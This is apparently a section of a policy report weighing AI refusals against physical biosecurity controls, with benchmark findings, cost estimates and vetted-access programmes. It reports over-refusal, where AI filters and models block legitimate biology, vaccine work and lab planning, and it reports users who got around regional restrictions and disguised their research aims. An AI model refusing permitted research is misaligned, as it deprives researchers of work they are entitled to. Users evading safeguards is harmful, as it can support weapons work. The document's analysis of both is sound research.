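Anthropic's argument for safeguards starts from the fact that legitimate and harmful biology can look alike. Researchers sometimes have to produce a dangerous substance to develop a treatment for it, and skilled attackers can present their work as ordinary research. If a company cannot reliably tell the two apart, and one mistake could be catastrophic, it may be right to block some harmless requests as a margin of safety. A developer can also have its safeguards working on the day it releases a model, while a government may take years to put physical controls on a new danger.

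Cases from September 2026 give this position some support. Anthropic reported blocking accounts in five cases where scientists had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). The users had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research, according to McPhillips' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Although the cases do not establish that anyone meant to build a weapon, they show that model safeguards can affect trained people, whom simple calculations often treat as unaffected by refusals.

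The main reply is that this protection covers only the company's own service. Anthropic could block the accounts, but the scientists kept their training and could look for another model. A screening law applies to buyers regardless of which model, if any, they used.

### The case for both

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, reads the same five cases as evidence of gaps in AI safety rules, DNA screening and federal oversight of risky research, and notes that Anthropic acted voluntarily. The best argument for strengthening several barriers is that each fails to stop different people. Refusals don't stop someone who uses another model, and supply controls don't stop an insider who already has materials.

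Money spent on one barrier is not available for another, so funders still have to choose between them. The report's running example, whose numbers are invented, shows what the choice depends on. After the other barriers have eroded, 1,000 people make attempts. Refusals cut the chance of passing the AI step from 0.4 to 0.1, except for people with a full substitute. Suppose the same money could either halve that 0.1 or pay for a physical check that stops a quarter of all remaining projects.

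| Share with a substitute | Successes before the extra effort | Prevented by better refusals | Prevented by the physical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 15.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 70% | 29.8 | 1.4 | 7.4 |

Improving refusals is better value only while fewer than a fifth of people have a substitute. Funding both barriers would prevent fewer successes than the two columns added together (6 rather than 7.2 in the first row), because some projects would fail at either barrier alone.

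Different numbers would move the break-even point, but improving refusals would still reduce risk less when the same help is available elsewhere. If good open-weight models already give the same answers, as they do for much general biological knowledge, extra effort should probably go into physical controls. Better refusals may be the quickest way to reduce risk when only the newest hosted models can help.

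### Legitimate biology that models refuse

Refusals also have drawbacks, mostly for researchers. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Each combination was given every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused legitimate work more often than hazardous work.

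Most of the refusals came from company filters, which acted before the model could reason about the task. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks and the model itself declined 4%. Combinations that were strict on one set of tasks were also strict on the other (correlation 0.91). Companies therefore seem to have differed more in how much biology they blocked than in how well they recognised danger.

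The comparison is a harder test than everyday use, because the designers made the hazardous tasks look ordinary and chose legitimate ones that sounded alarming. Wintermute and colleagues also caution that the legitimate tasks are not perfectly safe, so refusing one shows strictness but is not necessarily a mistake. Some agents recognised slightly more hazards when asked to judge whether a task was acceptable than when asked to perform it, but too few cases passed the filters for a firm conclusion.

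A second benchmark, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), found an even wider spread. It tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 protein-design prompts, grouped in sets of three that asked for the same task on a benign, a borderline and a dual-use target. Outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models.

Weidener and colleagues argue that the refusal rate is a poor measure of safety, and prefer one that subtracts the false alarm rate from the correct detection rate. A model that refused everything or nothing would score zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without detecting dual-use prompts any better, so by this measure its extra refusals were only false alarms. But the measure counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success, even though some of those prompts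 resemble the work of people who develop antidotes.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reaches a milder conclusion. The models that best refused dangerous requests also refused permissible ones more often, but mostly those close to dangerous knowledge, not plainly harmless biology. SecureBio calls the trade-off "real but bounded" and expects developers to reduce it by defining the line between permissible and dangerous requests more precisely. This is compatible with the other two studies, whose legitimate tasks are mostly near the same line. Much research on vaccines and treatments is also near that line, so the finding offers researchers limited comfort.

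### What a refusal costs in research

Anthropic's filters still send research questions from Fable 5.1 to Opus models. A diverted researcher gets help, but of lower quality. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. The benchmark covers more than biology, so it gives only a rough idea of how much quality the researcher loses.

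The same announcement gives a more direct example. Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, designed proteins to bind to 12 targets, which is a first step in developing many medicines. Outside laboratories found that nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. Biologists without vetted access cannot use the model for this.

Refusals do more damage in automated research, where one refusal can end a sequence of steps. Researchers, like attackers, must get past every barrier to succeed. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of refusal, about 40% of projects would fail.

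There is little direct evidence that AI safeguards delay vaccines. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist in Nigeria describes safeguards that restricted work on a vaccine the government had asked researchers to develop after a disease resurged. One account cannot show how common such restrictions are or how much they delay research, but it does identify a harm that calculations of misuse usually omit. Slower work on vaccines and diagnostics weakens the public health response, which is a barrier to mass harm and also protects people from natural outbreaks.

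In the expert survey's scenario where AI helps half of non-experts, the combined precautions lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that saves an expected 850 lives a year, and more for a larger epidemic. If a precaution caused a one-year delay to a medicine that would save 850 lives annually, the delay would cancel that year's benefit. There is no evidence that refusals have caused such a delay, but the comparison shows why burdens on research matter even when the danger is catastrophic.

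### How vetted access has worked

Developers respond to these drawbacks by giving trusted researchers looser safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", and it offers a less restricted service to selected institutions after considering their biosafety and security. Its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, was previously limited to selected customers but has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since 11 September, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

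OpenAI has also tried to speed up defensive work. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) describes a programme from late May that sponsors vetted developers of pandemic preparedness tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, OpenAI pays for the developers' access to the model, and their tools support early warning, diagnostics and vaccine development. If the programme succeeds, a restricted model could strengthen the public health barrier while refusals protect an earlier one.

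Anthropic has widened access more slowly. It reported that by late August it had enrolled the first participants in its life sciences programme, while most biologists remained limited to Opus models. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations, and the company was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the successor model, Mythos 5.2, is likewise open only to vetted organisations.

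Vetting by organisation suits universities and drug companies, which can document their security and have staff to complete an application, but works less well for small laboratories, independent researchers and scientists in poorer countries. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a subscriber of about three years complains that OpenAI's model still blocked ordinary laboratory planning a year after an earlier report of the same problem. This is only one complaint, but it comes from the kind of user institutional programmes can easily miss.

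There seem to be no public figures on how many researchers apply for vetted access, how long they wait, how many the companies reject, or how many approved users cause concern. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether vetted access removes most of the burden of refusals or only the part that falls on large institutions.

### Privacy and the burden on DNA suppliers

Monitoring reduces users' privacy, which matters to companies with valuable unpublished research. Some of these companies have insisted that AI developers retain none of their data, but a developer that keeps no records will struggle to track an account's activity over weeks. Anthropic's proposed solution, which it began introducing in autumn 2026, stores the data in cloud systems that the customer controls. By default, the customer's staff carry out any human review.

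A careful employer may be better able than Anthropic to recognise odd behaviour by one of its scientists. But an organisation with something to hide would be reviewing itself, so the arrangement depends heavily on automated detection and on how well Anthropic checks its customers. The arrangement protects privacy best when the customer is trustworthy.

Suppliers bear the costs of DNA screening, which include software, staff and customer checks. A legal requirement would extend these costs to the companies that now avoid them. Franz argues that a requirement could help American companies, which already lead in security and market share. This is plausible for large suppliers, but less so for the small ones that Mehta and Hopkins worry about.

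Screening probably disrupts research less than a broad AI filter does, because it applies only when someone places an order and most orders contain nothing of concern. No public study seems to compare how much each disrupts research for the same reduction in risk. That comparison would be more useful for setting priorities than another survey of the overall risk.

### Questions for an assessor

1. Which actors would the measure stop? Its effect needs a separate estimate for novices, trained individuals, groups, insiders and states, weighted by each one's chance of success.
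2. Which step does it protect? A measure at an easy step prevents little while a much harder step stops nearly everyone.
3. What could the same person do without the withheld help? A comparison with today's tools measures the current benefit, and a fixed older baseline keeps gradual increases in danger visible.
4. What share of blocked people could go elsewhere? The answer should cover other models, human experts and other suppliers, as well as how much of the lost help each would restore.
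5. What could make this barrier fail at the same time as others? Common causes include budget cuts, a single company's misjudgement, and an insider with access to several parts of the system.
6. What does it cost, and who pays? Blocked research, slower medical progress, lost privacy and suppliers' expenses all count, even when they do not appear in the developer's budget.
7. How often should someone repeat the assessment? Open-weight models trail hosted ones by only months, so twice a year is a sensible minimum, with an extra review after a major open-weight release or a change in screening rules.
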